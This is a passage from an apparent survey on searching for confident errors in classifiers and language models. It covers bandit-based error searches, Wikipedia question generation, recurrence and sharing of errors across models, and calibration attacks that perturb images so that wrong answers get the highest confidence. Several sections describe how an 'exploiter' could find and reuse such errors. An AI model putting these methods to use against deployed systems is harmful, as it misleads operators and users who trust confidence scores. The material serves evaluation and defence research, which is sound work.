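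The operator first picks a class in which false positives are harmful ("cat" in this case) and pools every input that the model put in that class with confidence above 0.65. To divide the pool into partitions, the algorithm considers many short descriptions, such as the presence of certain words in a review or certain patches in an image. A description is good if the inputs it covers resemble one another, in both their features and the model's confidence, and differ from the rest. The algorithm picks descriptions one at a time, preferring good ones that cover many inputs, until every input belongs to a partition.

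Next it has to decide which partition to draw from. This is a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payout rates, and each play both earns money and reveals something about that machine. Here each partition is a machine, and a play consists of checking one random input from it. The reward for checking input $x$ is

$$u(x)=\mathbb{1}[\text{the model is wrong on }x]-\gamma\,\mathrm{cost}(x)$$

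where the first term is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The cost of a check runs from 0 to 1. It grows with the length of a text and is always 1 for an image. Lakkaraju and colleagues set $\gamma=0.2$, so a mislabelled image earns 0.8 and a correctly labelled one loses 0.2.

The algorithm checks one input from each partition and from then on picks the partition $i$ with the highest value of

$$\bar u_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n_i}}$$

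Here $\bar u_i$ is the average reward from that partition so far, $n_i$ is the number of checks there, and $N$ is the total number of checks. The second term is a bonus for partitions the search has barely explored. Ordinary bandit algorithms are designed for machines whose payout rates stay the same, but each check removes an input from its partition. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore give old results less weight. A result counts half as much once its partition is half the size it was when the result was recorded.

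### A search over three partitions

In a hypothetical example, a language model has given 300 answers, split into three partitions of 100, and the search has checked 60 of them. For simplicity, checks cost nothing and old results keep their full weight. The algorithm does not know the error rates in the third column.

| Partition | Confidence | True error rate | Checked | Errors found | Average plus bonus |
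|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital cities | 0.95 | 5% | 10 | 0 | 0.00 + 0.90 = 0.90 |
| Quotations | 0.90 | 30% | 20 | 6 | 0.30 + 0.64 = 0.94 |
| Crossword clues | 0.60 | 40% | 30 | 12 | 0.40 + 0.52 = 0.92 |

The algorithm next checks an answer about quotations, even though the crossword clues have the higher error rate so far. If that answer is correct, the value for quotations drops to 0.91 and the algorithm returns to the crossword clues. The value for capital cities is never much lower, because ten checks without an error are weak evidence that there are none.

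The search has found 18 errors. Random checking would have found about 15, and someone who knew the error rates in advance would have checked only crossword clues and found about 24. Because the budget is so small, the search uses much of it to learn which partition has the highest error rate.

### Results on biased classifiers

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on classifiers whose training data they had deliberately skewed to cause errors. For two collections of 10,000 sentences from film websites, they deleted groups of examples from the training data. For a set of 50,000 Amazon reviews, they trained on reviews of electronics and tested on reviews of books. For 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs, they trained on black dogs and on cats of any other colour. The search could check up to 20% of each pool.

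They measured success by *regret*, which is how much less reward a search earns than one that always picks the best partition. Their bandit had the lowest regret on three of the four datasets, and a standard bandit did slightly better on the Amazon reviews. The whole method also beat several simpler rules, including checking predictions at random and checking the least confident ones first. It beat two other rules that looked for inputs unlike the training data, even though those rules had access to that data and the bandit did not.

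In one run on the pictures, the search kept returning to partitions of white chihuahuas and brown dogs. It spent few checks on white cats, a type of picture the classifier had been trained on. It moved on from the chihuahuas only after checking all of them.

### Errors that the confidence score already predicts

In the three-partition example, the bandit selects the crossword clues most often in the long run, even though the model's confidence there is accurate: it reports 0.60 and is right 60% of the time. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (Maurer and Bennette, 2018) makes this objection to the earlier searches, since finding one error in ten answers at confidence 0.9 only confirms that the score is accurate.

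They propose to credit a search only for errors beyond what the stated confidence predicts. If a search checks answers with confidences $c_1,\dots,c_B$ and finds $k$ errors, its *standardized discovery ratio* is

$$\frac{k}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}(1-c_j)}$$

The ratio's denominator is the number of errors a calibrated model would make on those answers. In the example, using the ratio reverses the order of the two most error-prone partitions.

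| Where the 60 checks go | Errors found | Errors predicted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossword clues only | 24 | 24 | 1.0 |
| Quotations only | 18 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Capital cities only | 3 | 3 | 1.0 |
| The bandit's choices | 18 | 14.5 | 1.2 |

If someone bets against the model at its own odds, as in the earlier example, the ratio is their payout per dollar staked. The ratio becomes erratic at very high confidence. Ten answers at confidence 0.99 should contain 0.1 errors on average, so a single error gives a ratio of 10.

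Maurer and Bennette also designed a search to go with this criterion. It rewards an error at confidence $c$ with $\log\frac{1}{1-c}$, which is 0.92 at confidence 0.6 and 2.30 at 0.9. The reward grows with confidence because someone would have to check about $1/(1-c)$ answers from a calibrated model to find one error, and the logarithm keeps the search from focusing on extremely rare errors. The method subtracts a penalty if the errors already found are far from most of the pool. The penalty comes from the problem of placing warehouses near customers, hence the "facility locations" of the title. After every check, the search refits a simple statistical model that estimates each input's chance of being an error, then picks the input with the highest expected gain.

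Ignoring the penalty, a check in the example now earns an average of 0.69 for quotations, 0.37 for crossword clues and 0.15 for capital cities, so the search favors questions on which the model is overconfident. The reward only roughly matches the criterion, though, because calibrated answers still earn something. They earn the most when confidence is near 0.63, so the reward still somewhat encourages checking answers that the model gives with only moderate confidence.

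Maurer and Bennette compared four searches on data similar to Lakkaraju and colleagues', with 100 checks for every 1,000 inputs. On the two sets of film sentences, the classifiers were most overconfident just above the 0.65 cut-off, and all four searches did about equally well, including the simple rule of checking the least confident predictions first. The classifiers for Amazon reviews and for pictures were most overconfident at higher confidence, and on those datasets the new search usually had the highest ratio. On the pictures, its median ratio was 1.6 times that of the bandit, which did no better than the simple rule. The bandit's advantage in the original experiments therefore depends partly on counting every error equally.

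### Letting people edit the inputs

All of these searches can find only errors that are already in the pool. *Contradict the Machine* (Vandenhof and Law, 2019) avoids this limit with the hybrid of human and automated search mentioned in the previous section, in which crowd workers can create new examples. A bandit algorithm picks one of the rules that approximate the model's confident predictions, for instance that a review containing "best" and not "bad" is positive. A worker then sees a review that fits the rule. If the model has misclassified the review, the worker reports the error. Otherwise, the worker rewrites the review to be negative while still fitting the rule.

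On three collections of text, this method earned 67.5%, 32.1% and 68.5% more total reward than the bandit of Lakkaraju and colleagues. Choosing the rules at random worked about as well as choosing them with a bandit, so the bandit contributed little to the gain. The rules helped a great deal on two of the three collections. On the third they described the model poorly, with a precision of only 60.7%. The reward again counts every error above a threshold equally, so Maurer and Bennette's objection applies too.

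### Searching Wikipedia for a language model's errors

A language model can be asked anything, so there is no fixed set of questions to search for errors, and finding errors also requires knowing the correct answers. Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, use the English Wikipedia to supply both questions and answers. They divide it into 28.8 million paragraphs and have another language model, GPT-4o, write questions that a given paragraph answers. Their algorithm, *Stochastic Error Ascent*, looks for paragraphs similar to those the target model has already answered questions about incorrectly.

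1. The search starts with 40 random paragraphs from 13 broad categories.
2. GPT-4o writes 25 multiple-choice questions about each paragraph, some of them rewordings of others. The target model answers them without seeing the paragraph.
3. If the target gets more than half of a paragraph's questions wrong, the paragraph becomes a "source error".
4. For each source error, the search retrieves the 50 paragraphs closest to it in meaning. To save time, it compares page summaries first and then the paragraphs on the best-matching pages. It draws 40 of the retrieved paragraphs at random for the next round.
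5. The search keeps a record of which paragraphs led to which. It drops a source error if the paragraphs that descend from it have an average error rate below 50%.

Twenty rounds produce 20,000 questions. Song and colleagues ran the search on eight models, including GPT-4o itself, o1-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B. Writing the questions cost $28 to $33 per model. Getting the answers cost from 35 cents for GPT-4o-mini to $48 for DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length even about multiple-choice questions. The whole search cost about $29 to $77 per model.

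To test whether the search strategy matters, the researchers ran the algorithm on four of the models with paragraphs picked at random in every round. The cumulative error rate barely rose in 20 rounds, while with the full algorithm it climbed steeply at first and then levelled off. A version without step 5 matched the full algorithm for a few rounds, then fell behind as it followed unproductive leads, though it still found more errors than random selection. The errors of language models thus cluster by subject closely enough for an algorithm to follow them.

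The comparisons with other methods are harder to interpret. The models got 38% of Stochastic Error Ascent's questions wrong on average, against 30% of the same number of questions from AutoBencher, which builds difficult tests from Wikipedia topics. On DeepSeek-V3 the difference was larger, 42% against 26%. Song and colleagues also report finding 40.7 times as many errors as Automated Capability Discovery, but this compares failed paragraphs with failed tasks. At an error rate of 38%, 20,000 questions would yield about 7,600 wrong answers for a cent or less each, though many would be the same mistake in different words.

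Faulty questions may also account for some of the errors. Five students checked 1,000 questions against the source paragraphs and found every reference answer correct. But when the researchers gave GPT-4o the relevant facts along with 1,000 questions it had got wrong, it answered only 28.6% correctly. They conclude that the model relies on its memory over the text it is given. Ambiguous questions could also explain the low score, since the students checked only whether the paragraph supported the answer.

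The questions are about obscure facts, such as the year a particular scholar received a doctorate or the gallery that held an exhibition in 2019. When asked to write freely about them, GPT-4o gave fluent, detailed wrong answers. In one case, it wrongly said that a photographer's series was in the 2019 Whitney Biennial and explained how well the work suited the event. An exploiter would want this kind of error, but the search does not record how confident the model is.

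### Alternating between broad and local search

A search that follows past failures may keep testing similar questions. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that switches between two modes. In the broad mode, a language model sees a sample of the questions so far and writes one on a different topic. In the local mode, it makes a small change to an existing question, such as replacing one name with another. This model, GPT-5.2 in the main experiments, can search the web and run code to establish the right answer.

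The search arranges its questions in a tree, in which each new question branches off from the one that prompted it. To choose where to branch next, the algorithm starts at the root and moves down a level at a time. At each level it picks the branch with the highest value of

$$\frac{E}{n}+\beta\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of questions that the search has already grown from that branch, $E$ is how many of them the target model got wrong, and $N$ is the corresponding count one level up. This is the bandit rule again, with $\beta$ setting the size of the bonus. The same rule chooses between the broad and local modes at the top of the tree. When the target has answered the new question, the algorithm updates the counts along the path. It stops after a set number of questions.

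Huang and colleagues ran the search on 12 models, starting from questions in five public benchmarks. Error rates on the new questions ranged from 31% for GPT-oss-20b on one benchmark to 90% for the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b on another. The Llama model's error rates were 71% to 90%, compared with 38% to 67% on questions from AutoDetect, an earlier method that used the same question writer. Each question cost about 5 to 10 cents, at least twelve times as much as in Stochastic Error Ascent, because the writer looks things up and checks its answers.

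It is less clear how much of this success comes from the search. Questions deeper in the tree had higher error rates on four of the five benchmarks, as one would expect if the algorithm was learning, but the balance between broad and local search had no consistent relation to the error rate. The main comparison is with other methods rather than random branching, so part of the result may reflect GPT-5.2's ability to write hard questions.

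After the search, an algorithm groups the failures by both kind of mistake and topic. For four of the models it found 10 to 19 groups, while the failures on existing benchmarks formed only 2 to 6. An exploiter could write new questions that follow a group's pattern. In five models, 32% to 51% of the failures fitted into no group, so they would not help in this way.

### Natural questions about meetings

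Questions about doctorates and exhibitions might look odd in ordinary use. *Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi et al., 2026) restricts its search to questions that a meeting participant might ask an AI assistant afterwards. The assistant has the transcript and only needs to report accurately what people said.

One language model, the planner, chooses which kinds of question to try, such as who made a proposal or in what order things happened. It receives the results of earlier questions but never the transcript. A second model takes the transcript and writes the questions, and a filter removes any that sound like exam questions. An evaluator, which is not told why the search chose the question, then scores the assistant's answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy and completeness. A score of 3 or less on either counts as a failure. The search runs for 20 rounds of 10 questions per transcript,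 and a bandit-style scoreboard tracks which kinds of question have led to failures.

Khairy and colleagues compared several versions of the search on five transcripts, with three runs each and 200 questions per run.

| How the search chooses questions | Failures per 100 questions | Tokens per failure |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 7.1 | 2.14 million |
| One question at a time instead of ten | 6.5 | 3.05 million |
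| No scoreboard | 6.2 | 2.27 million |
| All 200 questions written in advance | 4.5 | 3.93 million |
| Random kinds of question | 2.9 | 5.27 million |

The full method found about 2.5 times as many failures per question as the random version. The two did equally well in the first round, but by the fifteenth the full method had found 3.5 times as many failures in total, which suggests that its advantage came from learning rather than from a better starting list. Removing the scoreboard made no statistically significant difference, so the planner's reading of the record seems to matter more than the bandit formula. Vandenhof and Law's result with random rules also suggests this.

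Even the full method found only about 14 failures in 200 questions. The main experiments tested a version of GPT-5.2, a strong model, with fair questions about a text it could read. On a larger set of 20 transcripts, GPT-5.2 failed 5.2% of the time, compared with 15.3% for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. The evaluator is also a language model, and 15% of the failures it flagged in a validation test were false alarms. That share could be higher where real failures are rare.

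Failures found on the strongest assistant were the most reusable. Weaker models in the same family failed on 51% to 54% of those questions, while the strongest failed on only 17% to 20% of the questions found on weaker models. The searches on three assistants produced 1,047 questions, and all five models tested failed on 124 of them.

Khairy and colleagues call the most common type of failure, at 27.3%, "overconfident paraphrase". This label describes the content of an answer. The evaluator scores accuracy and completeness, and the search uses no confidence score.

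### From finding errors to finding overconfidence

These three searches of language models maximise errors rather than the excess of confidence over accuracy, so Maurer and Bennette's 2018 objection applies to all of them. If a model gets 40% of some group of questions wrong and reports a confidence of 0.6 on them, each search would favour that group, even though it would be useless to someone who wants errors that pass an acceptance threshold.

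The difference may sometimes be small in practice. If a model reports nearly the same confidence on every question, its predicted error rate is also nearly constant, so the questions with the most errors are also those with the most overconfidence. Sánchez found something close to this in recent models, which stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. The difference matters more when confidence scores vary from question to question, as those based on token probabilities do.

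To search for overconfidence directly, an algorithm would have to record a confidence score $c$ with every answer. It would also have to obtain the score in the same way each time, since Kim and Kang showed how much it depends on the preceding text. The reward for a checked answer would become

$$v=\mathbb{1}[\text{the answer is wrong}]-(1-c)$$

At confidence 0.9, $v$ is 0.9 for a wrong answer and −0.1 for a right one. The average of $v$ over a group of questions is the model's average confidence minus its accuracy on them. In the three-partition example, this average is 0.20 for the quotations and zero for the other two partitions, so a bandit with $v$ as its reward would settle on the quotations. For a bettor, $v$ is the profit on one contract.

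The reward of a bandit is easy to change. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) did so for a different purpose in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*. They tested an airline booking agent on 70 scenarios and weighted each failure by its seriousness, from 1 for a failed look-up to 5 for an irreversible action. A good search helps most when few trials can be run. With 50 trials, their search found 86% of the weighted failures that a search with perfect foresight could have found, while an even spread of trials found 25%. With 700 of the 824 recorded trials, the figures were nearly 100% and 81%.

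Other work from 2026 supplies parts of a search for overconfidence. The method of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar comes closest to a full search, because it estimates the gap between confidence and accuracy at each point and shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident there. It learns which questions to average together by making the average gaps as far from zero as possible. A penalty stops it from isolating single questions, whose averages would be pure noise. In a simulation with 10,000 examples and a known pattern of miscalibration, its estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true gaps. However, the method works on answers that someone has already checked and does not choose what to check next.

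*Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (Okutomi, 2026) ranks 11 subject areas partly by how often GPT-4.1-mini is wrong with a stated confidence of 0.8 or more, which happened on 21.1% of 532 yes-or-no questions. It too audits a fixed set of questions, and it counts an error at 0.8 the same as one at 0.99. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) instead allocates an evaluation budget to find prompts that a model handles correctly in a few tries but would fail in a longer series. It ignores confidence when counting failures.

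No published search algorithm yet appears to reward excess confidence when testing a language model on a limited budget. Cost is unlikely to be the reason, because Stochastic Error Ascent already collects 20,000 graded answers for less than 80 dollars. Asking for a confidence score with each multiple-choice answer would add only a few words.

A more serious difficulty is that small gaps between confidence and accuracy take many checks to detect. Suppose a model reports 0.9 confidence on some kind of question. If it is wrong 30% of the time, about 21 checks are enough to put the measured gap two standard errors above zero. If it is wrong 15% of the time, about 200 checks are needed.

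A search over many groups will also find some that look overconfident only by chance. If a model is perfectly calibrated at confidence 0.9 on each of 100 groups, and the search checks ten answers in each, about seven groups will show three or more errors, which looks like serious overconfidence. The total of $v$ over all the checks is not biased in this way, because the algorithm chooses each answer before learning whether it is right. But anyone who wants to exploit or repair the worst group first has to test it again on new questions.

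## Confident errors that language models repeat

Finding a confident error takes work, and the error is useful to an attacker only if the model repeats it. A language model picks its words partly at random, and its answer also depends on the text around the question, so a model that was confidently wrong once may be right the next time. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured how often errors recur and whether confidence scores can help detect them.

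### Wrong answers to questions a model can answer

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for confident wrong answers to questions that a model can answer correctly. This restriction rules out errors caused by learning a false fact. They tested small open models from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families, most with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on factual questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

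1. The model sees three solved examples and then the question. It answers once by taking the most probable token at each step, and five more times with some randomness. It counts as knowing the answer only if all six attempts match the reference answer exactly.
2. The researchers ask the question again after a short piece of text. In one version, a child wants help with a school project. In the other, two students called Alice and Bob are taking a test that they only need to pass, and the text contains a few spelling mistakes. Neither version hints at a wrong answer.
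3. If the reference answer is missing from the new reply, the reply is a possible error. The researchers discarded synonyms, near matches and other doubtful cases, which removed 10% to 45% of these replies.
4. They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the runner-up's, and *semantic entropy*. The last groups ten sampled answers by meaning and is low when nearly all of them mean the same thing.

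An error counted as certain if the model's certainty was above the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones, and between 10% and 40% of the errors were above it. The chat version of Llama, for example, could correctly state that concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off hydrogen chloride, but after the child's request it answered "hydrogen gas" with a probability of 0.98.

The cut-off was sometimes low, such as a probability of 0.5 for the base version of Mistral. About 20% of that version's errors exceeded it. In the chat version, about 20% of the errors had a probability above 0.9. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma model was as certain of its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly more certain.

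Some of the published examples are not clearly errors. When asked for the measure of the number of species in an area, Gemma answered "species richness", which is the usual term, but the reference answer is "biodiversity". Gemma's chat version named Molly Parker as the mother in *Lost in Space*. She played the part in the 2018 remake, but the reference answer is June Lockhart, who played it in the 1960s series. The prompts also contained one solved example instead of three, so the added text may not explain every change of answer.

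### How often the same errors come back

To measure recurrence, Simhi and colleagues compared the high-certainty errors under the two prompts. They used *Jaccard similarity*, the number of questions with such errors under both prompts divided by the number with them under at least one. It ranged from 7% to 36%, depending on the model, question set and measure of certainty, compared with 2% to 13% for randomly chosen errors.

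If two sets are the same size and have similarity $J$, a share $2J/(1+J)$ of each set also appears in the other. An error made with certainty under one prompt therefore had very roughly a 13% to 53% chance of also being made with certainty under the other. An exploiter who asks the questions can raise this chance by keeping the wording fixed.

Some of this overlap arises because a question tends to get a similar confidence score under both prompts, whether high or low. The least certain errors also recurred more often than random ones. In base models, they recurred nearly as often as the most certain errors. In chat models, with certainty measured by first-token probability, the similarity was 1.7 to 2.5 times as high for the most certain errors as for the least certain.

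A follow-up by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, used more prompts, including 56 written to resemble ordinary requests. It also gives a direct measure of how stable answers are when nothing changes but the random choice of words. Of the questions that a model missed at least once in six attempts, it missed 88% to 93% every time. (Exact matching inflates this somewhat, since it rejects a correct answer in different words on every attempt.)

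Changing the prompt produced errors on 3% to 14% of the questions that a model had answered correctly all six times. Even instructions to be accurate had this effect. After one such instruction, Llama changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. Models made between 9% and 43% of their errors under the ordinary requests with high certainty, depending on the model, prompt, question set and measure.

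These errors are still uncommon. On Natural Questions, Mistral got about 9% of the known questions wrong under ordinary requests. About 40% of those errors counted as certain by the probability measure, which is nearly 4% of all known questions. On TriviaQA, such errors made up about 1%. To find them efficiently, an exploiter would need one of the search procedures from the previous section. An exploiter could also use questions entirely unknown to the model.

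Some evidence suggests that such errors have a common cause inside the model. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise errors from a model's internal activity under one kind of prompt, and it worked almost as well under the other kinds. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, trace overconfident errors to particular attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They report that switching off a handful of heads in each of three small models improved calibration and preserved accuracy.

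### Familiar words with a special meaning

Contracts and technical manuals often define a familiar word in an unusual way, and a model that hasn't seen the definition will rely on the ordinary meaning. Wu and Xiao's *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) gives the example of a distribution agreement in which "Trademarks" means only the names listed in an exhibit. A separate reporting clause requires the distributor to tell the manufacturer when someone uses the Trademarks without permission, so the distributor doesn't have to report the use of a similar name that the exhibit leaves out. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra gets this wrong if it sees only the reporting clause, but gets it right if it also sees the definition.

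Software that answers questions about long documents usually shows the model only a few retrieved passages, so the model often lacks text it needs. In Wu and Xiao's tests on contracts, the retrieved passages included the relevant definition only 29% to 44% of the time. Anyone who has read the whole contract could pick questions that depend on its definitions.

A controlled test used a vocabulary invented for a trading desk and a restaurant group, with common words given new meanings, made-up words, and words in their usual meaning. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 761 multiple-choice questions about these words without seeing the definitions, once with its most probable answer and then ten times with random sampling. It got 229 wrong the first time, and on 93 of those it gave the same wrong answer in all ten samples. An exploiter could ask those 93 questions again and expect the same wrong answers.

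Wu and Xiao then tested whether the model's own signals could separate its errors from its correct answers. They used disagreement among the ten samples, the entropy of the votes (zero when all ten pick the same option and highest when they are evenly spread), and stated confidence. They report the results as *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a stronger warning than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means that every wrong answer gets a stronger warning than every right one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

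| Kind of word | Errors | Same error in all ten samples | Error survives a majority vote | AUROC, disagreement | AUROC, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, redefined | 168 of 461 | 44% | 65% | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Made up | 40 of 158 | 30% | 58% | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Usual meaning | 21 of 142 | 33% | 43% | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| All | 229 of 761 | 41% | 62% | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Vote entropy gave the same AUROC as disagreement. The AUROC figures come from 456 of the questions. For comparison, agreement among samples had an AUROC of about 0.82 in the experiment on short factual questions by Matta and colleagues, described earlier.

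The redefined words are the most useful to an exploiter, because the model makes the most errors on them and its confidence gives the least warning of those errors. An AUROC of 0.46 would mean that the model is slightly more confident when it is wrong than when it is right, although the uncertainty range, 0.38 to 0.55, includes 0.5, which is no better than chance. If confidence carries no information about which answers are wrong, raising the acceptance threshold doesn't help, because it removes right and wrong answers in about the same proportion.

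Confidence scores worked better once the model had the missing information. Wu and Xiao also tested Jev, a model designed to report its own confidence. On the contract questions, its confidence scores had an AUROC of 0.64 without a definition and 0.87 with a short explanation drafted from the contract. The explanation also changed which questions Jev got wrong, so the two figures describe different sets of errors.

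### Why self-agreement misses a consistent error

Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a question with probability $q$ each time. As the number of samples grows, the share with that answer approaches $q$. More samples give a more precise estimate of how often the model gives that answer, but no new information about whether it is true. If $q=0.98$, ten samples will all give the wrong answer about 82% of the time.

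Majority voting can make an error more likely if the model makes it on most of its attempts. If $q=0.7$, a single answer is wrong in this way 70% of the time, but the majority of eleven answers is wrong 92% of the time. Voting helps only with errors that the model makes on a minority of its attempts.

The experiments in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* support the same conclusion. Simhi and colleagues tried rejecting answers based on variety among samples, predictive entropy, or first-token probability. All three methods missed a substantial share of the errors, and variety among samples performed worst.

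### Conditions that raise overconfidence

Asking a model to judge its own answer is not an independent check either, because models tend to be more confident in answers presented as their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* measured this bias by presenting each option in multiple-choice questions as either the model's answer or the user's. Across six open models, confidence in the "own" answer was higher by an average of 16 percentage points when computed from the probability of "true", and by 27 points when the model chose from a scale of phrases such as "very high". For GPT-5.2, the difference was 8 to 22 points, depending on the method.

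Only one of the four options can be right, so their confidence scores should add up to 100%. The totals averaged 198% to 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's. Putting the model's answer in the user's message before asking for a score is therefore a simple way to reduce the overconfidence, though much of it remains.

Training a model to act as a chat assistant also raises overconfidence. In the same experiments, it increased the expected calibration error (ECE) of token-probability confidence by an average of 13 percentage points, and using the chat format added nearly 3 more. Accuracy rose at the same time.

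Calibration also varies with the type of question, though less consistently. Chhikara asked six models 4,326 short factual questions. For GPT-4o, ECE was 0.35 on questions about places, 0.41 on dates, 0.51 on people and 0.53 on numbers. Four of the other five models had their highest ECE on dates or people. As with GRACE, some of the difference may come from accuracy rather than confidence.

In Chhikara's test, plausible wrong options, known as distractors, reduced overconfidence on average. When GPT-4o had to choose between the correct answer and three distractors, its accuracy rose from 35% to 73% and its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.45 to 0.04. However, it switched to a wrong answer on 137 questions, about 9% of those it had answered correctly without options. The list always included the correct answer, which helps a model a great deal, so the result is weak evidence about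 prompts that offer only wrong options.

### Comparing the answer with other models' answers

If a model always makes the same mistake, a different model may not. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, turn this idea into a score. Let $S$ be the average similarity in meaning between a model's own answers to a question, and let $C$ be the average similarity between its answers and those of a group of other models. They add two terms:

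$$\underbrace{(1-S)}_{\text{disagreement with itself}}+\underbrace{(S-C)}_{\text{extra disagreement with others}}=1-C$$

If a model repeats the same wrong answer every time, $S=1$ and the first term is zero. If the other models' answers have an average similarity of 0.3 to it, the second term and the total are both 0.7. Self-agreement cancels out of the sum, so the combined score measures only how far the model's answers differ from the group's.

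The researchers tested five open chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks, with 100 prompts each. They compared ten answers from one model with ten answers split evenly across all five. Over all tasks combined, AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.75. The largest gain, 0.15, was on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

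Disagreement between models was most useful for detecting errors that a model repeats consistently. Among the 5% of answers that a model gave most consistently, wrong answers differed from other models' answers significantly more than right ones did. Some earlier methods consult other models only when the first one seems unsure, so they would skip these cases.

The practical gains are modest. When the models declined the 20% of HotpotQA questions with the worst scores, accuracy on the rest was 69.2% with the combined score and 66.2% with self-agreement. The method can also penalise a model for knowing more than the others. On one set of maths problems, Llama was the most accurate of the five models, and the combined score lowered its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.63.

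Gains were also small on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this to the many acceptable ways to answer such questions. Another likely reason is that the models have learned the same misconceptions from similar text. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement between models will understate uncertainty if all the models have similar training data.

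### Errors that models share

How often two models share an error seems to depend on its cause. *HACK* found little overlap between two models' errors on questions where both knew the answers (a Jaccard similarity of 0.09 to 0.16), so checking answers against a second model would expose most of these errors.

Missing definitions are different, because every model lacks the same information and is likely to fall back on the same ordinary meaning. On the 456 synthetic questions that both models answered, DeepSeek V4 Flash also missed 78% of those that GPT-6-astra missed. If their errors were independent, the figure would be 29%. Wu and Xiao's percentages imply roughly these counts:

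| | DeepSeek right | DeepSeek wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-astra right | 308 | 65 |
| GPT-6-astra wrong | 18 | 65 |

Suppose an operator accepts GPT-6-astra's answer only when DeepSeek agrees. If the two models always chose the same wrong option on the 65 questions they both missed, 65 of 373 accepted answers would be wrong, or 17%, compared with 18% without the check. If they instead chose at random among the three wrong options, about 7% would be wrong. The ordinary meaning of a word usually favours one option, so 17% is probably closer to the truth.

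The overlap was also high on questions from Reddit communities (70%) and from the documentation of a cryptocurrency exchange (94%, counting errors by either of two other models). These figures are less reliable. Language models wrote the questions and answer keys, and a faulty key makes several models look wrong at once. Two other models checked samples of 20 questions from each set. Both agreed with the key on 18 of the synthetic questions, but on only three from Reddit and five from the exchange.

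Because models share errors, an exploiter can also prepare questions without querying the target model. Wu and Xiao gave a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, the questions without the definitions and ranked them by how little probability it assigned to the correct option. Anyone who knows the answers can do this on their own computer. The ranking predicted DeepSeek's errors on the synthetic questions with an AUROC of 0.85, far better than DeepSeek's own confidence did.

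On 6,529 questions about contracts, GPT-5.6-terra had an estimated error rate of 13%. The 23% of questions that were hardest for the small model contained 66% of the errors, so their error rate was about 38%. By the selection bound given earlier, the error rate in any 23% of the questions could be at most 57%. The small model's ranking also worked for words in their usual meaning, so it reflects general difficulty as well as missing definitions, but the distinction doesn't matter to an exploiter.

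Supplying the missing information can work better for such errors than consulting another model. On the synthetic questions, the source definition raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 70% to 97%, while a definition that DeepSeek wrote from its own knowledge raised it only to 71%. The benefit was smaller on real contracts, where the extracted definitions raised GPT-5.6-terra's accuracy from 79% to 84%. They corrected 163 of its 320 errors but turned 83 correct answers into wrong ones.

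## Attacks that change a classifier's confidence but not its answer

Someone who can alter a model's input can raise the model's low confidence in a wrong answer or lower its confidence in a correct one, so they don't have to search for confident errors. Researchers first developed these calibration attacks for image classifiers, because an attacker can change every pixel of a photograph by an amount too small to notice.

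An image classifier gives each class a probability, and these add up to 1. Its answer is the class with the highest probability, and that probability usually serves as its confidence score. Two classes tie for the highest probability at the *decision boundary* between them, so confidence is low near a boundary and tends to rise with distance from it. An ordinary attack changes the answer by pushing an image across the boundary, while a calibration attack changes only the confidence by moving the image closer to the boundary or further away without crossing it.

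### Giving wrong answers the highest scores

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an attack that moves correctly classified images towards the decision boundary and misclassified images away from it. The attack requires the true label of each image.

1. For every colour value in the image, on a scale from 0 to 1, compute whether raising it would raise or lower the classifier's confidence in its answer.
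2. Change every value by a small amount $\varepsilon$, in the direction that lowers confidence if the answer is right and raises it if the answer is wrong.
3. If the answer has changed, halve $\varepsilon$ and try again, up to 15 times. If that fails, leave the image alone.

A white-box attacker uses the classifier itself for the first step, while a black-box attacker uses other networks instead and needs to see only the classifier's answers.

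Galil and El-Yaniv tested the attack on *selective prediction*, in which a system answers only the inputs with the highest confidence. The share it answers is its *coverage*. They averaged the error rate among the answered inputs over all levels of coverage. For EfficientNet-B0 on the 50,000 ImageNet test images, a white-box attack with $\varepsilon=0.005$ raised this average from 6.9% to 55.3%. Accuracy over all images stayed at 77.67%, but almost all of the most confident 20% of answers were wrong.

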